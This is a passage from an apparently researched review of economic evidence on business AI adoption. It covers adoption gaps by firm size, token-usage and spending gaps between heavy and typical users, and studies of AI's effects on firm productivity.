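The adoption gap is growing in percentage points, but not clearly as a ratio. The table compares the American firm size groups with the lowest and highest adoption rates. Its figures come from Willison's charts, and those in the first two rows are approximate readings.

| Date and question | Lowest | Highest | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
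| Late 2023, producing goods or services | 3% | 5% | 2 | 1.7 |
| September 2025, producing goods or services | 7% | 13% | 6 | 1.9 |
| October 2026, any business function | 21.1% | 40.7% | 19.6 | 1.9 |

Over the first two years, the gap in points roughly tripled. The ratio may have risen slightly or not at all, because an error of half a point in the 2023 figures could put that year's ratio anywhere from 1.3 to 2.2. The gap jumped to almost 20 points in 2026 partly because the question was broader, so the jump isn't good evidence of a sudden surge by large firms.

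Since the survey question changed, AI adoption seems to have risen first among large firms. The U.S. Census Bureau found that between December 2025 and May 2026, adoption rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Adoption among firms with one to four employees then rose from under 20% in May to an average of 23.3% by October. The rate at the largest firms rose from 37% to 40.7%, so the ratio of their rate to the small firms' rate fell slightly.

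Differences between European countries changed in a similar way. Bick and colleagues report that the standard deviation of national adoption rates, which measures how spread out they are, doubled from 4.9 percentage points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025. They describe this as early leaders pulling further ahead. But average adoption in the EU grew by a factor of two and a half over the same period, so the spread narrowed relative to the average.

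It is normal for the percentage-point gap in adoption between large and small firms to grow while a technology spreads, even if small firms eventually catch up. Suppose adoption among large firms goes from 5% to 15, 40, 70 and 90% in successive years, and small firms follow the same path one year later. The gap is 10 points in the second year, then 25, 30 and 20. The ratio of large-firm to small-firm adoption falls throughout, from 3 to 1.3. American adoption is still at an early stage, so the figures so far cannot show whether small firms are merely late or will stay behind.

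The trend may also become harder to follow. On October 19, 2026, the Census Bureau changed its wording again because of an executive order. According to Willison, it now asks whether businesses use "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI.

### How widely adopters use AI

In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking detailed questions about AI in its survey, and about 117,000 businesses responded. Bonney and colleagues used the answers to study how much adopters do with AI. They looked at whether a firm used AI, in which of 15 business functions, and for which of its workers' tasks.

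Most adopters (57%) used AI in three or fewer business functions. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%), and information technology (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common, although these are the core of a manufacturer's or wholesaler's business. Adoption was highest among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, at 50 to 60%.

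Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some employees evidently use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it. The reverse also happens, as when a firm runs AI in its fraud checks without any employee using it directly. Workers used generative AI mostly for writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%), and analysing documents (47%). In 65% of firms, workers used AI for at most three kinds of task.

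Firms that used AI more broadly also reported better commercial performance. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports this correlation for the number of business functions and worker tasks in which firms used AI, and for their investment in changes such as training, new workflows and technology. The correlation is weak evidence that AI improved performance, because a firm with growing sales has more money for experiments and probably more departments in which to try them. The survey also relies on firms' own assessments of their performance rather than their accounts.

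Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment, and 66% used it solely to help workers with their tasks. These reductions were more common where firms used AI in more functions or invested more in changing their operations. Workers' own use of AI had no significant link to reductions once Bonney and colleagues accounted for those two factors. For example, a firm that rebuilds its invoicing around AI may be more likely to need fewer clerks than one whose clerks use a chatbot to draft letters.

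### The largest public companies

The largest American public companies are much more likely than smaller ones to buy AI for their whole organisation. In *How Organizations Use AI*, economists from OpenAI, Columbia and Wharton compared 417 companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise with 11,784 that had not. The median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion and about 2,900 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-adopter.

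Companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt the product. That is a large difference, because only about 3% of the companies compared were adopters. Those in the top quarter were 7.2 points more likely.

Adoption was much less closely linked to productivity than to revenue. A company with 2.7 times another's revenue per employee was only 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to adopt AI. Adoption was also more common among companies that had spent more per employee on research in earlier years, and among those that had spent more on administration and marketing. Both kinds of spending are used as a rough measure of intangible capital. The link with administration and marketing spending was no longer statistically significant when technology and research-heavy industries were excluded.

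Among companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, larger ones had fewer weekly users, sent fewer messages and generated fewer tokens per employee. This may be partly because usage is averaged over all employees, including those without access. If a bank with 50,000 employees gives the product to one division of 2,000, it counts as an adopter, but its usage is divided by all 50,000. Adoption rates may therefore overstate how far ahead the largest companies are.

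Because the study covers only one product, some of the results may reflect who chooses OpenAI rather than who uses AI. The economists argue that this could make the measured differences too small if large companies are also more likely to buy from rivals. To avoid revealing commercial information, they also included only a random sample of adopters, which probably reduces the measured differences further.

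The results also cannot be extended to start-ups or small private firms, because every company in this comparison is public. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the subject, employs three of the five authors and paid the other two as contractors.

### Why adoption follows size and management

The price of the software explains little of the gap. Bick and colleagues note that a ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and basic versions of the main chatbots are free. The larger costs come from connecting AI to a firm's own data and systems, checking it for legal and security risks, and reorganising work around it. Many of these costs are fixed, so smaller firms pay more per employee. A $100,000 security review, for example, would come to $20 per employee in a firm of 5,000 and $5,000 per employee in a firm of 20.

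From 2021 to 2025, AI adoption in the EU was lower in industries where more firms reported that they lacked data or expertise, that AI was incompatible with their systems, or that they had no use for it. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found this by using Eurostat's survey to compare 24 industries in 15 EU countries. This link grew stronger over the period, while the links with cost and with legal and privacy concerns grew weaker. It is uncertain what causes what, because firms may notice a shortage of expertise only after they start to use AI.

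Cette and colleagues also found that adoption was higher in industries that had already invested in computing skills and organisational capital, and lower where regulation limited competition among suppliers of important inputs, such as energy and business services. Similar barriers to competition seem to have widened the productivity gap in services before AI.

Calvino and colleagues found that firms with better-educated staff, stronger computing skills and more digital systems were more likely to adopt AI. Adopters were also more productive than other firms, but these advantages explained part of the productivity gap. In the seven countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, use of AI at work was 25 percentage points higher among workers with a university degree than among those without one.

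In Britain, better-managed firms are more likely to use AI. The Office for National Statistics scores firms' management using 23 questions about how they set targets, track performance, solve problems, and train and promote staff. In 2023, 20% of firms in the top tenth by management score used AI, compared with 2% in the bottom tenth.

AI might itself improve management, so Coyle and colleagues linked firms' AI adoption in 2023 to their management scores in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Firms with higher scores in 2020 were more likely to use AI in 2023, even after accounting for productivity, size, industry, age, region and ownership. Good management was also more closely linked with AI than with cloud computing, robotics or specialised software. Firms that were good at setting targets adopted AI more, as did those that let local managers develop products.

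The study may understate the role of management. Half of the firms said AI was not applicable to their business, and Coyle and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. Some of those firms surely had no use for AI in 2023, but others may have been too badly run to see how they could use it. However, the 2020 scores cannot rule out a common cause, such as an ambitious owner who improves management and likes new technology.

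Employers' day-to-day practices also seem to matter. Bick and colleagues found that workers used AI more if their employer encouraged it or provided a tool, but training made no clear difference. Differences in the mix of workers and firms accounted for 55% of the gap in use between the United States and the six European countries. Adding differences in employers' encouragement accounted for nearly all of it. Encouragement alone might not close the gap, however, because managers are more likely to encourage the use of AI where it is already proving useful.

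## Are the heaviest AI users pulling away from typical firms?

Among OpenAI's business customers, the heaviest users pulled well ahead of typical firms in the first half of 2026. Payment records from another company show an even larger gap in spending, but the ratio of heavy to typical spending hardly changed between July and October. Neither source measures how much firms benefit from the AI they use.

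### OpenAI's two measures

OpenAI has published two sets of figures on this gap, in *B2B Signals* (2026), released in May, and *Enterprise signals*, released in August. Both count tokens and call the heaviest users "frontier firms", but they define the groups differently.

| | May report | August report |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest users | Firm at the 95th percentile | Top 10% of firms each month |
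| Typical firms | Firm at the 50th percentile | 45th to 55th percentile each month |
| Measure | Tokens per worker | Output tokens per active user |
| Earlier ratio | 2 (April 2025) | 2.6 (January 2026) |
| Later ratio | 3.5 (published May 2026) | 8.3 (June 2026) |

These figures should not be read as a single rise from 2 to 8.3, because gaps in tokens per worker and tokens per active user are not directly comparable. If one firm has twice as many active users as another firm of the same size, and each user generates twice as many tokens, the first firm generates four times as many tokens per worker but only twice as many per active user.

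The 8.3 figure also does not come from *How Organizations Use AI*, the working paper OpenAI released alongside the August report. The paper's data end in March 2026.

In June, the ratio was 11.7 in information and technology and 5.3 in manufacturing, the lowest of any industry. Typical firms generated similar numbers of tokens per user in every industry, so the difference between industries comes mostly from the heaviest users. Typical firms' AI use also grew over the year, by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 depending on the industry, but use among the heaviest users grew faster.

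OpenAI calculated that if typical firms had sent as many messages per worker as the heaviest users, the gap in May would have shrunk by only 36%. Taken literally, that would have raised a typical firm's tokens per worker to 1.9 times their actual level, compared with 3.5 times for a heavy user. This implies that the heaviest users sent about 1.9 times as many messages per worker, and that each of their messages generated about 1.8 times as many tokens. The gap was largest for Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, to which the heaviest users sent 16 times as many messages per worker. It was among the smallest for writing.

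Business use of AI has grown more intensive since then. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that between late April and late November, weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. These are averages across all users, so they cannot show whether the gap between firms kept growing.

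### How a few people can create the gap

An agent can work through a long task by itself, so a single request may generate far more text than a chat reply. In June, Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that OpenAI's enterprise customers generated in Codex and ChatGPT combined. *How Organizations Use AI* reports that up to March, the overwhelming majority still came from ChatGPT and other non-agent tools. The gap between firms therefore grew most while agents were becoming the main source of tokens.

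A few people who run agents can greatly raise a firm's average token use. Suppose each user in a typical firm generates 10,000 tokens. In another firm with 100 users, 90 do the same, and the other ten run agents that generate 740,000 tokens each. The second firm averages 83,000 tokens per user, 8.3 times the typical firm's average, even though 90% of its users generate no more than those at the typical firm. If only two of the 100 users had run agents, the ratio would have been about 2.5. An increase from two agent users to ten could therefore produce almost the whole rise that OpenAI measured between January and June.

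*How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Codex accounted for more than 85% of the average OpenAI employee's output tokens, but 99.8% of all the tokens generated inside the company, because Codex users generate far more tokens than other employees. By June, the top 1% of daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by using several agents at once. Few other companies are likely to use AI this heavily, but people outside OpenAI also run several agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users manage at least three agents at the same time at some point each week.

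Usage is similarly uneven at another supplier, OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from dozens of AI labs. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that accounts that behaved like agents made 21% of requests in November but used 79% of tokens. In October, the average agent request carried about 24 times as many tokens as a human one. That ratio cannot be applied to OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI's August report counts only output tokens. About 99% of the agents' tokens on OpenRouter were input, such as files and earlier results that an agent rereads at each step.

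Advanced use also appears to be more widespread at the firms that use AI most. In a given week, 21% of their active users use plugins, which can connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. For skills, which are reusable instructions for a task, the figures are 19% and 3%. These users are still a minority, so the firms probably fall somewhere between the 100-user example and a firm where everyone has changed how they work. The number of tokens generated by the median user in each firm would be a better guide than the average.

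Most of this use also seems to depend on employees starting the work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of company card purchases. Weekends should account for a larger share of token use if agents mostly ran around the clock without supervision.

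### Are the same firms staying ahead?

OpenAI picks the top 10% of firms afresh each month, so a growing gap between them and typical firms doesn't show that particular firms are moving further ahead. Suppose ten firms normally use the same amount of AI, and each spends a different month on a software project that multiplies its use by eight. The top firm would use eight times as much as a typical one every month, but all ten would have used the same amount after ten months. Agents make large bursts of use easier, so the monthly ratio could grow even if no firm stayed ahead for long.

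A better test would follow January's heaviest users through to June. *How Organizations Use AI* follows fixed groups of customers, but it groups them by when they joined rather than by how heavily they used the product. Firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 generated about four times as many tokens in March 2026 as they had that June. Use accelerated in early 2026 among both early and late adopters. These results show that established customers used much more AI, but not whether the heaviest users among them kept their lead.

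The typical firm may have changed as well. Total token output grew sevenfold over the same period, and about half of that growth came from new customers. If new customers start with light use, they would lower use at the middle of the ranking and make the gap look wider, even if every existing customer's use grew at the same pace.

Many OpenAI customers also use rival products, which do not appear in OpenAI's logs. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) analysed payments by businesses that use the corporate card company Ramp. In October, 40.6% of these businesses paid OpenAI and 44.8% paid Anthropic, but only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28% paid both. That is about 70% of OpenAI's customers in the data. A firm that uses ChatGPT for writing and Anthropic's Claude for coding could look typical in OpenAI's logs even though it is a heavy AI user overall.

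### What payment records show

Payment records can cover several suppliers, so they are a useful check on OpenAI's figures. According to TechInformed, Ramp uses data from more than 70,000 businesses and counts subscriptions, coding agents, tokens that developers buy directly, and rented computing power as AI spending. The table shows monthly spending per employee. The July figures come from PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI*, and the October figures come from Kharazian.

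| | July 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms | $7,400 | $10,200 | 38% |
| Top 10% of firms | about $650 | $801 | 23% |
| Median firm | $11.95 | $16.32 | 37% |
| Ratio, top 1% to median | 619 | 625 | |
| Ratio, top 10% to median | 54 | 49 | |

The top 1% of firms spent over 600 times as much on AI per employee as the median firm, but both increased their spending at about the same rate. The top 10% increased theirs more slowly than the median firm. In dollars, the gap between the top 1% and the median widened by about $2,800 a month. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's, because they start after its ratio had tripled, and token prices were falling. But they give reason to doubt that the ratio has kept rising at that pace.

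The heaviest spenders are also an unusual group. Kharazian reports that OpenAI and Anthropic receive 80% of their revenue from 1% of businesses, largely technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Some of the heaviest spenders' AI spending may not be for employees' own work. If a ten-person start-up sells a customer service chatbot, the tokens used to answer its customers' questions count towards its AI spending per employee.

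This makes the heaviest AI users a poor proxy for the leading firms in each industry. A wide gap between a software start-up and a plumbing company is weak evidence of whether the best plumbing companies are pulling away from the rest of their industry.

A survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), one of the US central bank's regional banks, found a smaller but still large gap. More than half of firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026, while the top 10% planned to spend at least $2,800, or 14 times as much. The $200 figure is close to Ramp's median of $16.32 a month, or $196 a year. The survey's ratio for the top 10% is lower partly because $2,800 is the least that firms in that group planned to spend, whereas Ramp reports what a firm inside the group spends. A few firms planned to spend far more than the rest, which raised the average to $3,108 per employee before the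 Atlanta Fed limited the effect of extreme answers. About nine in ten firms planned to spend less than that average.

So far, research using Microsoft's logs has not tracked a gap between heavy AI users and typical firms. *How Organizations Use AI* describes a study by Counts and colleagues that used Microsoft 365 Copilot records to show how the tasks people give Copilot vary by occupation and industry.

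### Do more tokens mean better performance?

Even a lasting gap in tokens could produce only a small gap in performance. In the 100-user example, suppose the ten people who run agents get 20% more done and everyone else works as before. Output per worker would then rise by about 2%, even though the firm generates 8.3 times as many tokens as a typical firm. If the agents produced code that nobody used, the firm's output might not rise at all.

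OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* acknowledges that a short response can be very valuable and a long one may add little. *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, also from OpenAI, says tokens are "not a direct measure of business value" and treats them as a rough measure of how much work employees ask AI to do.

The financial data in *How Organizations Use AI* give only weak support for a link between heavy AI use and firm performance. Public companies that generated the most tokens per employee tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee than light users, even after adjusting for industry and size. But in regressions with further controls, revenue per employee had no meaningful link with tokens per employee. Those regressions used earlier financial results to explain later AI use, so even a strong link would show which firms become heavy users, not what they gained from it. The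 data also end before agents came to produce most of the tokens.

Tokens become a less reliable measure as prices fall, because firms can afford to use them for less valuable work. On OpenRouter, paid tokens grew 52-fold between early January and late November 2026, but spending on them grew only 8.4-fold. Since early October, weekly spending there has lagged behind token use. OpenRouter suggests that businesses may be managing costs more carefully as "tokenmaxxing", the pursuit of high token use for its own sake, loses its appeal.

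OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how firms read these figures. *B2B Signals* advises companies to catch up by delegating more work to agents, which would increase their use of OpenAI's products. OpenAI also offers customers a comparison of their use with that of others. *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking more corporate customers and preparing to go public when it released the August figures. These interests are a better reason to question the emphasis on a "widening" gap than to doubt the token counts.

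OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told Capelouto that high token use does not necessarily mean higher productivity, and that the return on AI spending is "frankly difficult" to measure accurately. He compared the gap to earlier technological changes such as the arrival of the internet, when, he said, early adopters surged ahead and other firms caught up once the gains were proven. But lagging firms' catch-up in productivity slowed even as the internet spread. Firms that catch up in their use of a technology may therefore still gain less from it.

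## Does AI raise firms' productivity, and do leading firms gain more?

AI seems to have raised productivity slightly at the average firm that uses it, but the evidence that leading firms gain more is mixed. Estimates range from early losses in American factories to a gain of about 9% at listed companies with patents. Most executives surveyed in late 2025 had seen no effect. One large European study found gains only among medium-sized and large firms, while others found little difference by size. Very few studies have compared firms by how productive they were before they adopted AI.

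### What executives report

Of the nearly 6,000 executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* between November 2025 and January 2026, 89% reported that AI had not changed sales per employee at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over the next three years, or by 2.25% in the United States.

A second survey from the same months looks more favourable to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, how AI had affected output per worker. On average, the executives reported a gain of 1.8% in 2025 and expected a gain of 3.0% in 2026. These averages include firms that had not invested in AI, about 40% of the total in 2025.

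Firms in the survey also reported how much AI had changed their revenue and headcount, which gives a second measure of productivity gains. For example, if AI raised revenue by 1% and cut headcount by 0.5%, revenue per worker rose by about 1.5%. On this measure, the average gain was only 0.6% in 2025, with 1.8% expected in 2026, and at least three-quarters of firms had no gain in 2025. The two surveys' results are more similar than they appear from the headline figures, because most firms in both could not yet see any effect of AI on their sales per employee.

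The executives reported three times the gain that their own revenue figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the likely reason is delay, because a firm may improve its work this year and win the extra sales next year. In each sector, the gain executives reported for 2025 was about the same as the revenue gain they expected for 2026. That fits the explanation, but the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives.

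Competition may also have forced firms to pass the benefit on to customers through lower prices, so it would not show up in revenue figures. Or executives may overestimate the benefit of a tool they chose and paid for. The survey's broad answer ranges make the figures less precise, since an executive who thought the gain was 1% and one who thought it was 5% both counted as 3%. But the gap between the two measures remained when the economists used the bottom or the top of each range instead of the midpoint.

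Little of the gain came from extra equipment. Economists split growth in labour productivity into two parts:

growth in output per worker = α × growth in capital per worker + growth in TFP

α is the share of income that goes to capital. If α is 0.3 and a firm increases its capital per worker by 1%, output per worker should rise by 0.3%. In the survey, extra capital per worker accounted for only about 15% of the gain from AI. By contrast, during the 1990s computer boom, computer equipment and software contributed about as much to productivity growth as total factor productivity (TFP) did.

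One reason is that most firms rent AI. *AI, productivity, and work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues) reports that subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at those with at least 500 employees. Renting can also make the productivity gain look larger than it is, because revenue per worker doesn't subtract payments to suppliers. If AI brings in $60,000 of extra revenue and costs $20,000 in subscriptions, the firm's value added rises by at most $40,000.

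Gains were most closely linked with investing in AI to improve products and reach customers, and less with investing to cut costs. Some of the extra revenue may therefore have come from rivals. When one firm takes sales from another, the gap between them widens, but this adds little to their industry's productivity.

### What company accounts show

Researchers who use company accounts don't have to rely on managers' guesses about what AI did, but they must separate the effect of AI from everything else that makes one firm more productive than another. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this using the European Investment Bank's yearly survey of about 12,000 EU firms, linked to company accounts, for 2019 to 2024. A firm counted as an adopter if it used "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in at least part of its business,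 so the definition includes some older data tools.

Firms that adopted AI earned about 16% more revenue per employee than other firms of similar size and age in the same country, sector and year. Controlling for differences in assets, investment, profitability and debt reduced the advantage to 2.8%. Most of the original difference therefore seems to reflect which kinds of firms adopt AI, rather than the effect of adopting it.

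To deal with differences that accounts don't record, such as a talented manager, the economists turned to 800 American firms in the same survey. They matched each EU firm with the five most similar American firms in its sector and size class. The match used four characteristics:

- investment per employee
- whether the firm had issued bonds or shares
- whether it had introduced a new product, service or process
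- whether it tracked its performance with a formal monitoring system

The economists treated the EU firm as an adopter if at least three of the five American firms used AI, whether or not the EU firm used it. They reasoned that an American firm's decision to use AI cannot depend on the hidden strengths of a particular European firm. With this method, they estimated that AI raised revenue per employee by 4.1% and value added per employee by 3.4%, though the second estimate has weaker statistical support.

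The 4% figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 0.4% to 7.8%. The method may also attribute to AI gains that have other causes. Within a sector and size class, an EU firm counts as an adopter largely because of the four characteristics used to match it. Innovation and close monitoring can raise productivity without AI, and the final comparison does not hold them constant. British firms with better management were more likely to adopt AI, so part of the 4% may be the effect of good management.

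Aldasoro and colleagues found no effect on employment, and wages per employee were about 3% higher. They conclude that AI raised productivity through capital deepening (more capital per worker), but they infer this mainly from the stable employment. In the American survey, which included direct questions about capital, capital deepening played only a small part.

Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity: The Role of Innovation*, report the largest gain. They studied 2,600 listed American non-financial companies from 2011 to 2021, all of which had filed at least one patent. Using a commercial database that recorded when each company first installed an AI product, they compared changes at adopters with changes at companies that had not yet adopted. After adoption, companies' TFP rose by 8.9% relative to non-adopters. Adopters also filed more patents, and other inventors cited those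 patents more often. Patenting increased only after adoption, which makes it less likely that companies adopted AI because they were already becoming more inventive.

Because TFP at non-adopters fell, adopters' relative gain is larger than their own improvement. For example, if adopters' TFP rose by 5% and non-adopters' TFP fell by 4%, the ratio between the two would increase by about 9%. Acharya, Shao and Xu suggest that competition from adopters may have caused part of the decline. If so, AI widened the gap both by raising adopters' TFP and by lowering that of non-adopters. But some non-adopters may have been declining for other reasons, which would also explain why they did not buy AI.

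These companies are not representative of the average business. Together they filed about 790,000 successful patent applications in eleven years, while most firms never file one. The AI products of that period were also mainly predictive.

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni) also found a positive link between AI adoption and labour productivity in European data, strongest for image recognition and process automation. Causation could run in either direction, since productive firms can more easily afford AI.

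Differences in the kind of AI that firms use may explain part of the variation in estimated productivity effects. Castellacci points out that one firm can use many AI applications at once, so an estimate for the whole firm averages the effects of useful tools with those of tools that nobody uses. Only four of the 44 studies in his review recorded what firms were trying to achieve with AI.

### The productivity J-curve

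The table shows how the J-curve, in which productivity falls before it rises, could arise in an imaginary 100-worker factory that installs a system to spot faulty parts.

| Year | What happens | Output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The factory works as usual | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | Ten workers label pictures of faults and test the system, while false alarms stop the line | $8.7 million | $87,000 |
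| 2 | The system works, but some staff still check its results | $9.8 million | $98,000 |
| 3 | All staff are back at their usual work, and fewer parts go to waste | $11.0 million | $110,000 |

The fall in year 1 has two causes. Moving ten workers off the production line would by itself cut output to about $9 million. Those workers are producing a trained system and the knowledge of how to use it, which are valuable, but the accounts do not record them as output. The other $300,000 of the fall is a real loss from disruption. By year 3 the factory is earning a return on its unrecorded investment in the system and knowledge.

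McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found this pattern in American manufacturing and attribute the fall mainly to real disruption. With the Census Bureau, they surveyed factories about their use of AI in 2021 for tasks such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. About 23% used AI. They scored how widely each factory used it and measured effects per standard deviation of that score.

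Plants that used more AI were more productive, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for size and industry. When they also accounted for management and equipment, total factor productivity was 1.3% lower for each standard deviation increase in AI use. In a separate analysis that compared each of about 55,000 manufacturing firms with itself in 2012 and 2017, the productivity loss was about 2%.

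McElheran and colleagues do not regard their third estimate, a 44% loss in productivity, as typical. It uses an instrumental variable: whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants without this barrier used only about 0.08 standard deviations more AI, so the method multiplies the difference in productivity by about twelve to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation. The result also applies only to plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise, about 3% of the sample. Few of these plants kept much of their information in digital form, so they were badly prepared for AI.

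Results for firms with a single plant offer some support for the method. In these firms, expertise predicted neither AI use nor productivity. If expertise affected productivity in some way unrelated to AI, it should have done so in these firms too.

The plants also showed signs of disruption, and McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* that "AI isn't plug-and-play". AI use increased stocks of half-finished goods, which factories often hold when production is not running smoothly. Plants bought more industrial robots and cut their workforce. Older plants also gave up management practices that had worked well, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures. Giving up these practices could account for about half of their productivity loss.

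Later data show the recovery. From 2017 to 2021, firms that already used AI in 2017 grew faster than others in sales, employment and labour productivity. However, this comparison includes only firms that survived until 2021. If expensive AI projects helped put some firms out of business, the survivors' growth overstates the average return. The data also do not record when each firm adopted AI, so they cannot show how long the fall lasted.

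In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern among America's largest listed companies from 2016 to 2025. They used a language model to score the passages on AI in each company's annual report from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). In 2025, 21% of companies scored 4 or 5, up from 5% in 2022, and two-thirds of them were technology companies.

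Outside the technology sector, profit margins followed a J-curve as companies adopted AI. After adjusting for general trends, a company's profit margin was 2.7 percentage points lower when it was trying AI in particular products or processes than in years when it showed no use of AI, and 12.6 points higher when AI was deeply embedded. AI use had no significant link with revenue per employee. Margins can rise even when revenue per employee doesn't, for example if a company uses AI to waste less material.

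The evidence for this J-curve is weak at both ends. When the researchers compared companies only with others in the same sector and year, the early fall shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The large gain at the other end rests on 19 cases outside technology. To score 5, a company had to describe AI as central to its "strategy and financial performance", and companies may be more likely to write that after a profitable year. Yu and colleagues stress that their results are correlations.

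If the J-curve is common, estimates of AI's effect on the gap between firms depend on when researchers measure it. If leading firms adopt first, their productivity lead would shrink in the first year or two and then grow, so a short study could find a narrowing gap just before it widened. Firms with large cash reserves would also find it easier to get through the initial drop in productivity.

The J-curve may be shallower for generative AI because an office can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while the factories in the American study had to change physical production lines. Executives in the American survey reported delayed gains rather than losses.

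### Two ways AI could widen the gap

AI could widen the performance gap between large and small firms because more large firms adopt it, because large adopters gain more from it, or both. If the only cause is large firms' higher adoption rate, the gap should narrow again as more small firms adopt AI. If large firms gain more from the same technology, the wider gap could remain even after every firm has adopted it.

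The table compares the two effects, using rounded figures based on the European study. Weighted by value added, 45% of firms with more than 250 employees in that study used AI, compared with 24% of firms with 10 to 49. The last column shows how much the average large firm's lead would grow.

| Scenario | Adoption, large and small | Gain per adopter, large and small | Increase in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
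| Unequal adoption only | 45% and 24% | 4% and 4% | 0.8 points |
| Unequal gains only | 35% and 35% | 8% and 0% | 2.8 points |
| Both | 45% and 24% | 8% and 0% | 3.6 points |

These are one-off increases. In the 2000s, the gap between leading firms and laggards grew by 2.2 to 3.2 points every year. Those figures compare firms by productivity rather than size, so they give only a rough sense of scale. On these assumptions, the two effects together would widen the gap by no more than about two years of the earlier trend.

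Unequal adoption has the stronger support. Surveys in many countries show that large firms use AI more, and most studies find that AI has, on average, a small positive effect on productivity. But large firms are not always the most productive. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), McElheran, Yang and colleagues found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. OpenAI's study of public companies found only a weak link between productivity and adoption, while *Firm Data on AI* found higher use at more productive firms. Unequal adoption is therefore better evidence of a growing gap between large and small firms than between more and less productive firms.

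### Do large adopters gain more?

The best evidence for unequal gains is again the study by Aldasoro and colleagues. The table gives their estimates by firm size, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

| Employees | Effect on revenue per employee | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | −5.9% | −19% to +7% |
| 10–49 | −4.1% | −13% to +5% |
| 50–249 | +4.0% | −1% to +9% |
| 250 or more | +7.9% | +3% to +13% |

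The effect rises steadily with firm size, but only the estimate for the largest firms is clearly above zero. The ranges for small firms are wide enough to include both a serious loss and a gain as large as the average. The difference between large and medium-sized firms could easily be due to chance. The 12-point difference between large firms and those with 10 to 49 employees is stronger evidence that large firms gain more. The ranges are somewhat too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty from matching European firms with American ones.

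In a survey of American executives by Baslandze and colleagues, large and small firms reported almost the same productivity gains. Firms with at least 500 employees put their gain in output per worker at 2.1% in 2025, compared with 1.7% at smaller firms, and both groups expected about 3% in 2026. But the large firms expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7%, while the smaller firms expected AI to increase theirs very slightly. Revenue per worker could therefore still diverge, because large firms would have fewer people making their sales.

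In their study of patenting companies, Acharya, Shao and Xu found that AI did not increase innovation more at larger companies or at those with easier access to finance. The increase was greater at companies with a narrow range of business, possibly because their data are more consistent. These results are for innovation, which may not follow the same pattern as TFP. Even the smaller companies in the study were publicly listed, so they were much larger than a typical small business.

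In manufacturing, age and size seem to have opposite effects on how firms fare with AI. Losses were concentrated in older plants, and firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets lost less. McElheran and colleagues argue that if established firms suffer most, AI could eventually make industries less concentrated. But when one plant used AI, other plants in the same firm became more productive, even if they did not use it themselves. This benefit is estimated at about 40%, using the same kind of method as the 44% loss, so its size is just as uncertain. Only firms with several plants can benefit this way, and these tend to be large.

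Firms with more intangible capital may also gain more from AI. In the European study, the effect of AI was 2.4 percentage points larger for each additional 1% of its assets that a firm spent on software and data in the previous year, and 5.9 points larger for each additional 1% spent on staff training. Spending on machinery or research made no clear difference. If leading firms spend more on software and training, they should get more out of AI. But firms that spend heavily on training may also be better managed, and the study did not test whether they were already ahead.

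None of these studies directly tests whether leading firms gain more. A direct test would have to rank firms by their productivity before adoption, then compare adopters with non-adopters at each level. The non-adopters are needed because firms at the top in one year are often there partly through luck and tend to fall back, while firms at the bottom tend to recover. Without them, AI could seem to help weak firms catch up even if it had no effect.

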